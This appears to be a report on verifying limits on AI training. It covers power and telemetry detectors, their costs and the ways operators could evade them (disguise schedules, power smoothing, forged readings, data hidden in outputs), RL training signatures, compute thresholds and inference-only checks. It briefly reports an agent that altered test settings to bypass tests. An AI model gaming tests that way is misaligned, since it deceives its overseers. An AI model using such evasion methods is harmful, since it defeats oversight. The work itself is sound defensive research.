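Power draw is much less informative about how much computing took place, which matters if a rule permits training below a certain size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, expresses a chip's power draw as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead from idling and cooling. A meter records only P. On an NVIDIA A100, r varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data, so the same energy use could correspond to very different amounts of computing.

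In the worst case, the energy record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. This is an upper bound, but the researchers found a real schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. The bound fell to 0.059 only when they gave the verifier extra powers, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions.

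During OpenAI's summer pause, for example, a power meter at one of the company's data centres would have shown the rhythm of the smaller-scale training that continued, but little about its size. A complete halt to training at a site would be much easier to confirm.

### What disguise costs the operator

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. On the four models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises reduced training throughput by 28 to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For three of the disguises, a detector trained on the other kinds still caught the training at least 99% of the time. For the fourth, which reduced throughput by 34 to 69%, the detector caught it between 48 and 88% of the time (a 95% interval over the 17 models).

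An extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The rule searches for the dip in current during the weight update and requires most of the signal in the dip to be at low frequencies. The depth of the dip is 1 − (lowest average current over 20 milliseconds) / (median current). The researchers chose the threshold so that the rule would cause no new false alarms on the recordings they had, but it did cause some on recordings kept aside for testing.

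In the facility simulation, most attempts to disguise training failed. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows at 43 of them. Only one strategy hid most of the windows, and it made the model learn less from the same data. One version of it hid 55% of the windows, and the operator needed 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Another version hid 73% and needed 93% more compute, or 81% more after the researchers retuned the training settings. An operator would choose the second version because it hides more and needs less compute, so a realistic estimate for this strategy is closer to double the compute than to quadruple. The compute figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether they hold for models thousands of times larger.

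Even when a disguise hides 73% of windows, a verifier can catch most runs by combining the windows from a whole day. The combined test caught 44% of runs with the cheaper disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If the windows were independent, it would have caught practically every run in a day, but the windows of one run share the same basic rhythm. At some rhythms the tracker flagged only 1 to 7% of windows, barely more than at a compliant facility, so most of the remaining 13% of runs would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched.

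A company that competes on cost would have little reason to pay twice as much for a training run that is likely to be discovered. A government that badly wants a secret model might pay that much, but it would still get only about half as much progress from its chips. The rule would therefore still help if its purpose is to slow a race.

### Falsified readings and physical access

Chip counters are more reliable for catching a customer who rents chips than an operator who owns them. A cloud company can read the counters itself and the customer can't alter them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method could work with existing hardware. An operator that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help against that.

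Rahman and Tajdari list three protections their results require in this case. The monitoring software must read the counters by a route the operator can't tamper with, the chip must sign the readings so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier, and the verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is unaltered. According to the companion paper, neither the protected route nor monitoring firmware that can prove it is unaltered exists yet.

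Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the weakest design for on-chip metering, because chip makers built them for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, and that it should be enough, as in nuclear inspections, for tampering to leave evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signals that remain informative even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. Its tests still have to run on the operator's hardware.

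An external probe avoids forged readings, because the operator would have to change the workload to change the current. But the verifier needs physical access to the chips and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, probably a continuous presence on site. That is a lot to ask of a company with trade secrets, and even more of a rival state. A sealed meter at the power input is less intrusive, but the operator controls everything between it and the chips.

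Power smoothing is the facility detector's most serious weakness. To protect the grid, the operators of the 100-megawatt cluster smoothed the power draw of a large training job until its pulses disappeared, and performance fell by less than 3%. An operator could install such smoothing for legitimate reasons and also hide the training rhythm, with a small fraction of the 93% penalty that Kimpson and colleagues report for disguising it. In their simulation, filtering out nearly all of the swing around one cycle per second reduced detection to between 45 and 63%, but they did not model a completely flattened load. They suggest placing a second meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. That would work for a large battery at the edge of the site, but not for smoothing on the chips themselves, which is what that cluster used. A verifier might therefore also need a rule on smoothing,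 which grid operators would have good reason to oppose.

Comparing a chip's power readings with external measurements makes deception harder. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's across 49 workloads. During normal AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. Some disguises widened the gap to between 180 and 230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy with work that did not appear in the chip's counters.

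## What long-horizon reinforcement learning looks like in compute use

The power and telemetry detectors look for weight updates. When a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, the updates take up a minority of the time and sometimes run on a minority of the chips. Most of the remaining computation is inference, as the model attempts practice tasks. To recognise this kind of training, a verifier has to look for the whole cycle of attempts, scores and updates, part of which runs on servers without AI chips.

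### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the invoice task. Its engineers first build a practice version with invented invoices and bank statements, a fake email service, and a grader, a program that checks whether the right customers got a reminder. The training software then starts a batch of sandboxes, each with its own copy of the folder, and the model attempts the task in all of them at once. Each attempt, or rollout, continues until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps.

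The grader then scores each rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's procedure for programming tasks. The trainer (the software that updates the weights) extracts the agent's changes to the code, applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a second sandbox and runs tests there. It leaves out changes to the test settings, because an earlier agent had made such a change to bypass the tests.

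Amazon's runs turn these scores into a training signal by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several rollouts of the same task. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its score, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Say the model attempts the invoice task four times and only the second attempt reminds both customers. The scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The second rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The trainer then changes the weights so that the actions in the second rollout become more likely and those in the others less likely. In the simplest version, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, even if the rollout lasted an hour and a single bad step ruined it.

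If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some developers therefore keep generating rollouts until they have enough groups with mixed results, which makes the amount of work per update unpredictable.

Finally, the new weights go back to the chips that generate rollouts. In a synchronous design, those chips wait for the new weights before starting the next batch. In an asynchronous design, they keep generating rollouts while other chips compute the update, so some rollouts come from a slightly outdated model.

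### What developers have measured

Engineers publish measurements of this loop because they want to make it faster. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, profiled synchronous training on 16 NVIDIA H800 chips. Rollouts took over 70% of the time. The profile covers only five updates for each of two models, and the tasks were a simple grid game and household chores described in text, so it is modest evidence about frontier training.

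*ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, used more realistic work, training an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering with 32 H800s. Each iteration of the loop took 366 seconds on average, with 54% spent generating text, 23% training and 15% starting the sandboxes. Rollouts took 69% of the time if start-up is included, which is close to the ROSE result.

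Sandbox problems can change this timing a lot. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, a turn took 513 seconds on average, and start-up took up 78% of the rollout time. Such failures occurred about once every ten turns in Alibaba's production runs, until engineers improved how sandboxes load their files. A slow network could therefore mislead a verifier who expected an update every six minutes.

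Rollouts also vary widely in length. *HEDDLE* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the slowest rollout in a batch of programming tasks took more than four times as long as the median one. In the ROSE profile, three quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the rollout stage. In a synchronous run, chip activity should therefore start high, tail off as the last few rollouts finish, and jump again after the update.

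The sandboxes also leave records on a very large scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate agents. One job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of the platform, with nearly 160 ordinary servers, runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once. Half of the sandboxes last no more than about 15 to 17 minutes, but 1% last over three hours.

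Amazon's figures are smaller but break the work down by training run. Yan and colleagues counted 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks across 122 production runs of coding agents, or about 26,000 per run. Requests came in bursts. In one group of runs, the service created an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second, but it created 132 in one second when two runs started together.

These sandboxes are idle most of the time, so measuring power use would be a poor way to find them. In samples from two groups of Amazon's runs, waiting for the model's next action took up 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them. The platform's own records of which sandboxes it created, when, and for which job are more useful evidence.

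### Five possible signatures

These descriptions suggest five signs of long-horizon reinforcement learning. All of them have innocent look-alikes.

| Signature | Why training produces it | Innocent look-alike | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of identical sandboxes | A batch of rollouts starts together | Evaluation of a finished model | Bursts that recur for days, with new weights each time |
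| Many attempts at the same task | GRPO compares attempts within a group | Customers who run an agent several times and keep the best result | Whether the scores go to a trainer |
| Grading jobs | Every rollout needs a score | The automatic tests that software firms run on each change to their code | Whether a model or a person wrote the code, and where the result goes |
| Long-tailed completion times | A few attempts take far more steps than the rest | Customers' own agents, which also get easy and hard tasks | Probably nothing |
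| Regular weight transfers | Rollouts need the latest weights | A provider that loads a model onto more servers as demand rises | Whether the weights differ each time |

How well the first signature works depends on the developer. An Amazon run used between 24 and 88 task images (the packaged files and software from which sandboxes start). At 26,000 sandboxes per run, that is roughly 300 to 1,100 sandboxes per image, which would be easy to notice. But at DeepSeek, the median image was used for only three sandboxes in a job for containers and one for small virtual machines, the two main kinds of sandbox. A rule that flagged hundreds of identical sandboxes would probably catch the typical Amazon run but could miss much of what DeepSeek does.

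Operators have their own reason to track duplicates. *Venus RL* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) points out that the rollouts in a group start from the same template and run nearly the same set-up code, so their sandboxes can share memory. The paper's system does this and cuts the cost of sandboxes by up to 89%. An operator using such a system would need to know which sandboxes belong to the same group, and a verifier could ask for a record of this.

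Of the workloads that resemble long-horizon reinforcement learning, evaluation is the hardest to rule out. Huang and colleagues write that it follows a similar path to training, except that the rollouts measure the model instead of changing it. METR's time-horizon tests, for instance, involve repeated, scored attempts at each task. An evaluation can therefore produce bursts, repeated attempts, grading jobs and long tails together. Combining these four signs does little to distinguish training from evaluation, because an evaluation that shows one of them tends to show the others.

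A rule can avoid this problem by covering evaluation as well as training, as OpenAI's pause of September 2026 did for its most capable models. A burst of sandboxes running one of those models would then be suspicious whether it was for training or evaluation. However, developers would also be unable to test the models for safety.

Weight transfers distinguish training from evaluation better than the other signs, because evaluating a finished model doesn't change its weights. A full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is about 61 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size every few minutes would be conspicuous. But the transfers can be much smaller, because Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of a model's parameters stayed exactly the same from one update to the next. ROSE therefore sends only the changes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced the transfer time from 96 seconds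 to 21 on a fast link between clusters. On a link with one fortieth of the capacity, the transfer still took no more than 30 seconds. A bandwidth limit meant to block training would have to be correspondingly tighter.

### Why pre-training is easier to recognise

Agent training does not produce the steady pattern of activity across all chips that pre-training does. Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 chips for a week, and five chips generated rollouts for every one that computed updates. A power probe on one of those five would have recorded inference, because generating rollouts is inference even when it is part of a training run.

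Developers separate generation from updating because it saves time. In the RollArt experiments, the asynchronous design took about half as long per update as an improved synchronous one. Amazon's runs are also asynchronous, and most used eight chips for updates and eight for inference. This separation weakens the signature even when developers aren't trying to hide anything, and a rule requiring synchronous training to help inspectors would slow down honest developers.

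Interruptions make the rhythm even harder to see. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek routinely takes chips from training jobs to use elsewhere. The sandboxes keep their state, and the job resumes where it stopped when it gets chips again.

ROSE goes further and places rollouts on chips that are serving customers. Providers buy enough chips for peak demand, so much of their capacity is idle at other times. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight H800s, the chips' average computing utilisation was 18.9%. ROSE uses the idle capacity for rollouts and gives priority to customers' requests. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, its training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and customers' requests stayed within their time limits. The serving chips may also be in a different data centre from the chips that compute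 the updates. A meter at the serving data centre would record an inference service somewhat busier than usual. However, ROSE is a research system, and the paper contains no evidence that developers of frontier models train this way.

### A short measurement and a day's watch

How long a verifier needs to watch depends on whether the same chips both generate rollouts and update the model. In the RollArt profile, each turn takes 366 seconds, and the update takes 23% of that, or 84 seconds. If the run is synchronous, all its chips take part in the update, and the update is uninterrupted, a verifier who records 30 seconds at a random moment has a 15% chance of recording only the update, or (84 − 30)/366. The chance of recording none of it is 69%, or (366 − 84 − 30)/366.

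A day contains about 236 such updates. Of its 2,880 half-minute windows, about 425 fall entirely within an update and 1,980 entirely outside one. Suppose the verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which has a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. It would flag about 88 windows at a facility that did only inference and about 480 during the training run, even without counting the windows that fall partly within an update. A single short recording would usually miss this run, but a day's record would make it obvious if the classifier works as well on these updates as on ordinary training.

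When separate pools of chips generate rollouts and compute updates, the verifier needs to monitor more chips rather than monitor for longer. If a run on 3,000 chips has the same one-to-five split as Alibaba's, 500 chips compute updates and 2,500 generate rollouts. A record from one of the 2,500 contains no updates, whether it covers half a minute or a day. If the verifier picks k chips at random from the run, the chance of including at least one that computes updates is 1 − (5/6)ᵏ, which reaches 95% at 17 chips.

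That calculation assumes the verifier knows which chips belong to the run. If the same 500 chips are part of a fleet of 100,000, a random sample of 17 has only an 8% chance of including one of them, and the verifier would need to sample about 600 to raise that chance to 95%. If the 500 chips are at a site the verifier doesn't know about, the verifier can't find them by sampling the known sites.

Even when the verifier is monitoring the right chips, longer recordings help because the updating pool is often idle. In Alibaba's production run, waiting for rollouts took up to 62% of a turn, and the longest turn lasted an hour and a half. If the longest turn also had the largest share of waiting, and the waiting came in one stretch, the chips would be idle for 56 minutes. A five-minute recording during that turn would have a 57% chance of falling entirely within that idle period, whereas a full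 day of recording would cover at least 16 turns.

A meter on the whole building avoids the need to choose which chips to monitor, but the chips that update the model would account for a small part of what it measures. Kimpson and colleagues simulated facilities dominated by a single job and did not simulate a run in which only a sixth of the chips do any training.

All these calculations use detection rates from other kinds of training. Nobody appears to have tested a published detector on agentic reinforcement learning. The three studies of power and telemetry give no separate detection rate for it, and the papers on training systems measure speed, not how visible the training is to an outsider. The five signatures are therefore hypotheses, with no measured detection or false-alarm rates. A developer could test them fairly cheaply by running the same tasks once as training and once as evaluation,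 then giving an outside group the unlabeled records to classify.

### What happens to compute thresholds

A rule can limit or regulate the total amount of computing that goes into a model, rather than trying to recognise a kind of training by its pattern. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Such thresholds are attractive because a regulator can apply them before anyone has tested the model. They work well as long as more capable models need more computing to train.

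Extra inference weakens that link. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb:

effective size = log₁₀(pre-training operations) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference)

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference on a task has an effective size of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, although its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold. However, according to the essay, many methods stop improving well before inference increases that much.

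The updated version is more cautious. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that ten times more inference brings the same benefit as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and adds that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. The essay had a heading about "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, but Ord now writes of complicating it. This seems more accurate, because a threshold can still identify the developers of the largest models, though it becomes a poor guide to what someone can do with a smaller model and a large budget for running it.

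Adding deployment to the count would not solve this, because the total would depend on how each user runs the model. The Forethought essay points out that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses. It suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, but concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. Most models trained as agents would presumably fall into that category.

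One accounting question is whether rollouts, the inference done during training, count as training. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the trainer uses every rollout once, rollouts account for about a quarter of the operations. They still take most of the time, because chips generating text spend much of their time moving parameters in and out of memory. But developers discard many rollouts, which raises the rollouts' share of operations. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with a method that rejects groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, the number of rollouts for one update reached 5.7 times the intended batch. At that ratio, a rule that counted only weight updates would miss about two thirds of the operations.

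The boundary between training and inference is even less clear when one model's output becomes another model's training data. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. If so, those runs were inference when they took place and became part of training only when OpenAI used the results.

Reinforcement learning can use enough compute to affect whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, which he puts at around 10²⁶ operations. He adds that the reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have improved the model much.

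Useful agent training can also be far smaller. Alibaba trained its model for a commercial coding product. If 3,000 H800s had run at their rated speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second for the whole week, they would have added about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to the model's training total, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. The real figure was probably much lower, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and many of these were waiting for rollouts. Most of Amazon's runs used just 16 chips, although they trained a much smaller model. Alibaba's and Amazon's runs also fall outside the scope that Baker and colleagues chose for verification.

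A cap on a model's total training compute would block the reinforcement learning that makes it a better agent only if pre-training had already brought the model close to the cap. A separate cap on reinforcement learning could be much lower, but one low enough to cover a run on 16 chips would also apply to many companies that adapt models for their own products. The verifier would then have to distinguish their permitted training from the forbidden kind.

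## Checking that data centres run only approved models

If a rule bans all training on a given set of chips, the verifier doesn't have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. The chips may run only models on an agreed list, and anything else they do is a violation. Checking this is called inference-only verification. It is a central part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and plans about advanced AI.

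The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* mentions over a dozen supplements on how to implement the plan. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the devices the plan needs, the supplement on verification argues that the deal can hold only if each side can confirm the other's compliance without relying on trust.

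### What the operator has to prove

The operator first declares its AI chips. The two sides then agree on a list of approved models, including the exact weights and the code for running them. The operator then has to provide evidence that the declared chips run only what is on the list. Finding undeclared chips is a separate task that relies on inspections and chip registries.

Undeclared chips still affect how strict the checks need to be. The checks only need to make training on declared chips very slow, because beyond a certain point undeclared chips would be the faster way to train, and slowing the declared ones further would achieve little. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could secretly obtain between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. If the undeclared share is 0.1%, that point comes when training on declared chips is slowed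 by a factor of about 1,000. If it is 1.4%, the factor is about 70.

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes running inference inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that signs a statement of which code it is running. An outsider could then confirm that a particular output came from a particular model. By the paper's estimate, providers could comply with a requirement to do this within two to three years by adapting existing equipment. Google and Amazon don't currently offer it through their main model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it.

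A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. That may be enough for a national regulator, but a government that suspects the chip maker of helping its rival has little reason to accept the signature. Plan A therefore relies mostly on the cables and memory around the chips.

### Limits on traffic between racks

Racks of AI chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, so a verifier can hinder training by capping the traffic between racks, without reading its contents. A byte count then shows that the racks have not exchanged enough data to train a large model together at normal speed.

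Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the data rates of training and inference on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. Scher, who had helped to develop the idea, supervised the work. Two training runs averaged between 2 and 3 gigabytes a second, while a model answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second when producing one image every two seconds. Once the model had been loaded, a limit of 1 megabyte a second separated all the inference workloads from training.

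Larger systems need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, would exchange about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would be more than enough. If image traffic grows in proportion to the number of images, the same limit would allow about seven images a second, so a rack that mainly generates images might need a different limit.

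Now suppose an operator tries to train a model with a trillion parameters under the 10-megabyte limit. At one byte per parameter, an update contains 10¹² bytes, and sending it takes

10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training exchanges an update at every step, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable step length. Training would therefore be about 10,000 times slower, which is more than enough.

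An operator can reduce the slowdown from traffic limits by using a training method that needs less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one, DiLoCo, on a model with 8 billion parameters. It cut the data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it because the remaining traffic came in conspicuous bursts. Under a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run, at 2 gigabytes a second, needed roughly an hour and a half to send its 10 terabytes, so the limit would make training about 20 times slower. For a trillion-parameter model under the 10-megabyte limit, a rough calculation gives a slowdown of about ten times, assuming the same compression that developers used on a 72-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that such methods work as well on frontier models, but traffic limits alone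 may fall far short of a thousandfold slowdown.

The prototype also runs on the operator's own hardware, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say it is trivial to spoof in this form. Loading a model onto a rack exceeds the limit, so the verifier has to allow exceptions. Training that fits inside one rack does not exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights, and they acknowledge that the limits may not work against either.

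Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines such limits with a cap on how many chips can work closely together. The operator divides the chips into "pods" of restricted size, and traffic shapers throttle the pods' external traffic. The startup aims to make a model ten or more times larger than today's too expensive to train, but doesn't claim that this would rule out training. It proposes the scheme as a first phase, before network taps and replay.

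Even a perfect traffic limit could not enforce a list of approved models. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, it cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

### Replaying a sample of outputs

A verifier can check whether a running model is on the approved list by trying to reproduce some of its recorded outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

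Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment, where a computer recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing has changed. The computer also checks that the hash of the model's weights is on the approved list, then runs the model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded output. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the verifier gets only an answer in an agreed format, so customer data and business secrets stay hidden. Because the operator commits to the hashes before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, it can't alter the record afterwards.

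The verifier needs to replay only a small fraction of outputs. If it replays each output with probability r, then on average (1 − r)/r false outputs will pass before the verifier catches one. The chance that k false outputs all pass is (1 − r)ᵏ.

| Replay rate | False outputs expected to pass before the first is caught | False outputs needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
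| 1 in 100 | 99 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 million | About 3 million |

A million false outputs carry little data. At two bytes per token, an output of 1,000 tokens contains 2 kilobytes, so a trillion-byte update would fill 500 million outputs. Even if the verifier replayed only one output in a million, it could expect to replay about 500 of them.

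These numbers are based on the assumption that an honest replay always gives the same output as the original run. But a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and small rounding differences can change the result. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes exact replay possible by fixing everything that could affect the output, including the type of chip, the driver version, the clock speed and the random seed. The service also uses software whose results don't depend on how many requests a chip handles at once. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects related work, including a demonstration that inference can be reproduced exactly.

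Faulty hardware, for example, may still cause some mismatches. Suppose a data centre produces a billion outputs a day, the verifier replays one in 1,000, and one honest output in 10,000 fails to match. The verifier would find 100 mismatches a day at a compliant site. If it tolerated that rate, an operator with perfect hardware could send 100,000 false outputs a day, or 200 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Sending a trillion-byte update would then take almost 14 years. Even a fairly generous tolerance would therefore protect against full updates, though not against the theft of a short secret.

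Tolerance also makes it possible to hide messages in outputs that look normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study this as a way of stealing model weights and propose checks that provably limit it, under stated assumptions about whom the parties can trust. The same checks could limit how much hidden data an operator sends past a tap.

Control of the replay computer is a more political problem. A computer supplied by the verifier might leak the operator's weights, and one supplied by the operator might fake the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the computer disconnected from any outside network. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds repeated computation and cross-checks, so both sides have to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect. This may work, but each government would still have to let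 sensitive data into a room that its rival helped design.

### Wiping the memory

Replay verifies what leaves a rack but not what its chips do between outputs. An operator might use spare capacity for forbidden work and keep the results in memory. Wiping the memory regularly would erase those results, and the operator could then reload only approved models.

In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design reports testing a way to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the machine computes enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. If the machine had kept something else in those locations, it would have to recompute the missing data, which should take too long.

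The wipe is secure if q, the number of hashes the machine can compute before the deadline, is less than γ, the smallest number it needs to rebuild a missing piece. The main processor in the test computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 before the deadline. Amodo Design set γ at 65,536. A processor 1.7 times as fast could rebuild a missing piece in time, so the verifier has to know what hardware is in the rack, or choose a larger γ and accept a slower wipe.

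Amodo Design scaled up its test results to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or over 24 hours if 15 terabytes of disk storage were included. The disk estimate is based on a single one-terabyte drive, which slowed to an average of 160 mebibytes a second, far below its advertised speed. Writing to several drives in parallel might reduce the time. The firm has corrected its first published times, which left out part of the security requirement.

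All the devices must be wiped at the same time, since an operator could otherwise move data from one to another. Amodo Design expects the software that has to stay in memory during the wipe to take up less than one gibibyte, about a thousandth of the size of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The wipe could also miss spare capacity on drives, which a computer can't normally reach. Amodo Design estimates that a full rack has about 500 terabytes of memory. If 1% of that escaped the wipe, it could hold five copies of the model. Keeping the disks outside the racks would solve much of the problem, but the firm hasn't yet worked out what such a data centre would look like.

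Wipes are most useful when combined with traffic limits. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second can send at most 864 gigabytes in a day, so a daily wipe would erase an uncompressed one-terabyte update before the rack had finished sending it. A compressed update could still be sent before the wipe. If the storage were outside the rack, a daily wipe would take 43 minutes, or 3% of the day.

In reinforcement learning, rollouts on monitored chips could serve weight updates that the operator computes elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three checks meant to prevent this:

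- Wipes every few minutes would erase new weights before the operator had finished loading them onto the inference servers.
- A proof of work or of memory would account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, leaving at most 5% for secret rollouts.
- Recomputing outputs would reduce the amount of data that an operator could hide in them.

The essay estimates that aggressive measures of this kind could probably delay developers by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. But wipes every few minutes look unrealistic with current methods. If a wipe takes 43 minutes and a rack works for five minutes between wipes, the rack spends about 90% of its time being wiped.

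### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the proof would show that the model with a certain hash produced a certain output from a certain input. The verifier would check the proof and compare the model's hash with the approved list, without handling the weights. That would avoid the argument about who controls the replay computer.

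The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computing power they need, although proving only a sample of tokens reduces the problem. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, an operator that sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. About a billion false tokens would then pass before the verifier could expect to catch one. They would carry around 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a trillion-byte update. But if each proof also had to cover a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same computing power would prove only one token in 10 trillion, and the false tokens could carry 20 terabytes, enough for 20 full updates. Whether zero-knowledge proofs are practical could therefore depend on how much of the prompt each proof has to cover.

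MIRI's system overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the sealed environment once the proofs are mature. Using them to prove that a training run followed agreed rules is more ambitious. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that this can be done for frontier models, although earlier assessments called zero-knowledge proofs promising but not yet practical at that scale.

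Reuter and colleagues' *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) instead relies on the fact that inference consists of many small, separate computations. A workload is compartmentalised if the operator can divide it into pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Customers' requests naturally meet this condition. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the answer can be reproduced from just the prompt and the fixed model.

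Frontier training can't be divided in this way. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens requires all those tokens, about 2 terabytes, or a million times as much data as the long prompt. Cutting the run into short steps doesn't help, because each step starts from the current weights and the training software's other records. For a trillion-parameter model, these can easily reach 10 terabytes. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their test during a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to cheat, and that the test wouldn't require developers to reveal confidential information.

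This idea is promising because it relies on a basic difference between training and inference, not on how today's software works. But the claim covers only frontier training, so a small run that improves an existing model might pass. The difference also concerns only the size of the computations, so a compartmentalised workload could still run an unapproved model. The verifier would need another check, such as replay, to confirm that the model is on the approved list.

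### Which parts have been built

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. It wants operators to be able to prove, among other things, that the model they are serving is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Lucid Computing is running a separate test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Those results should be more informative than the firms' own demonstrations, since both firms have an interest in the technology succeeding.

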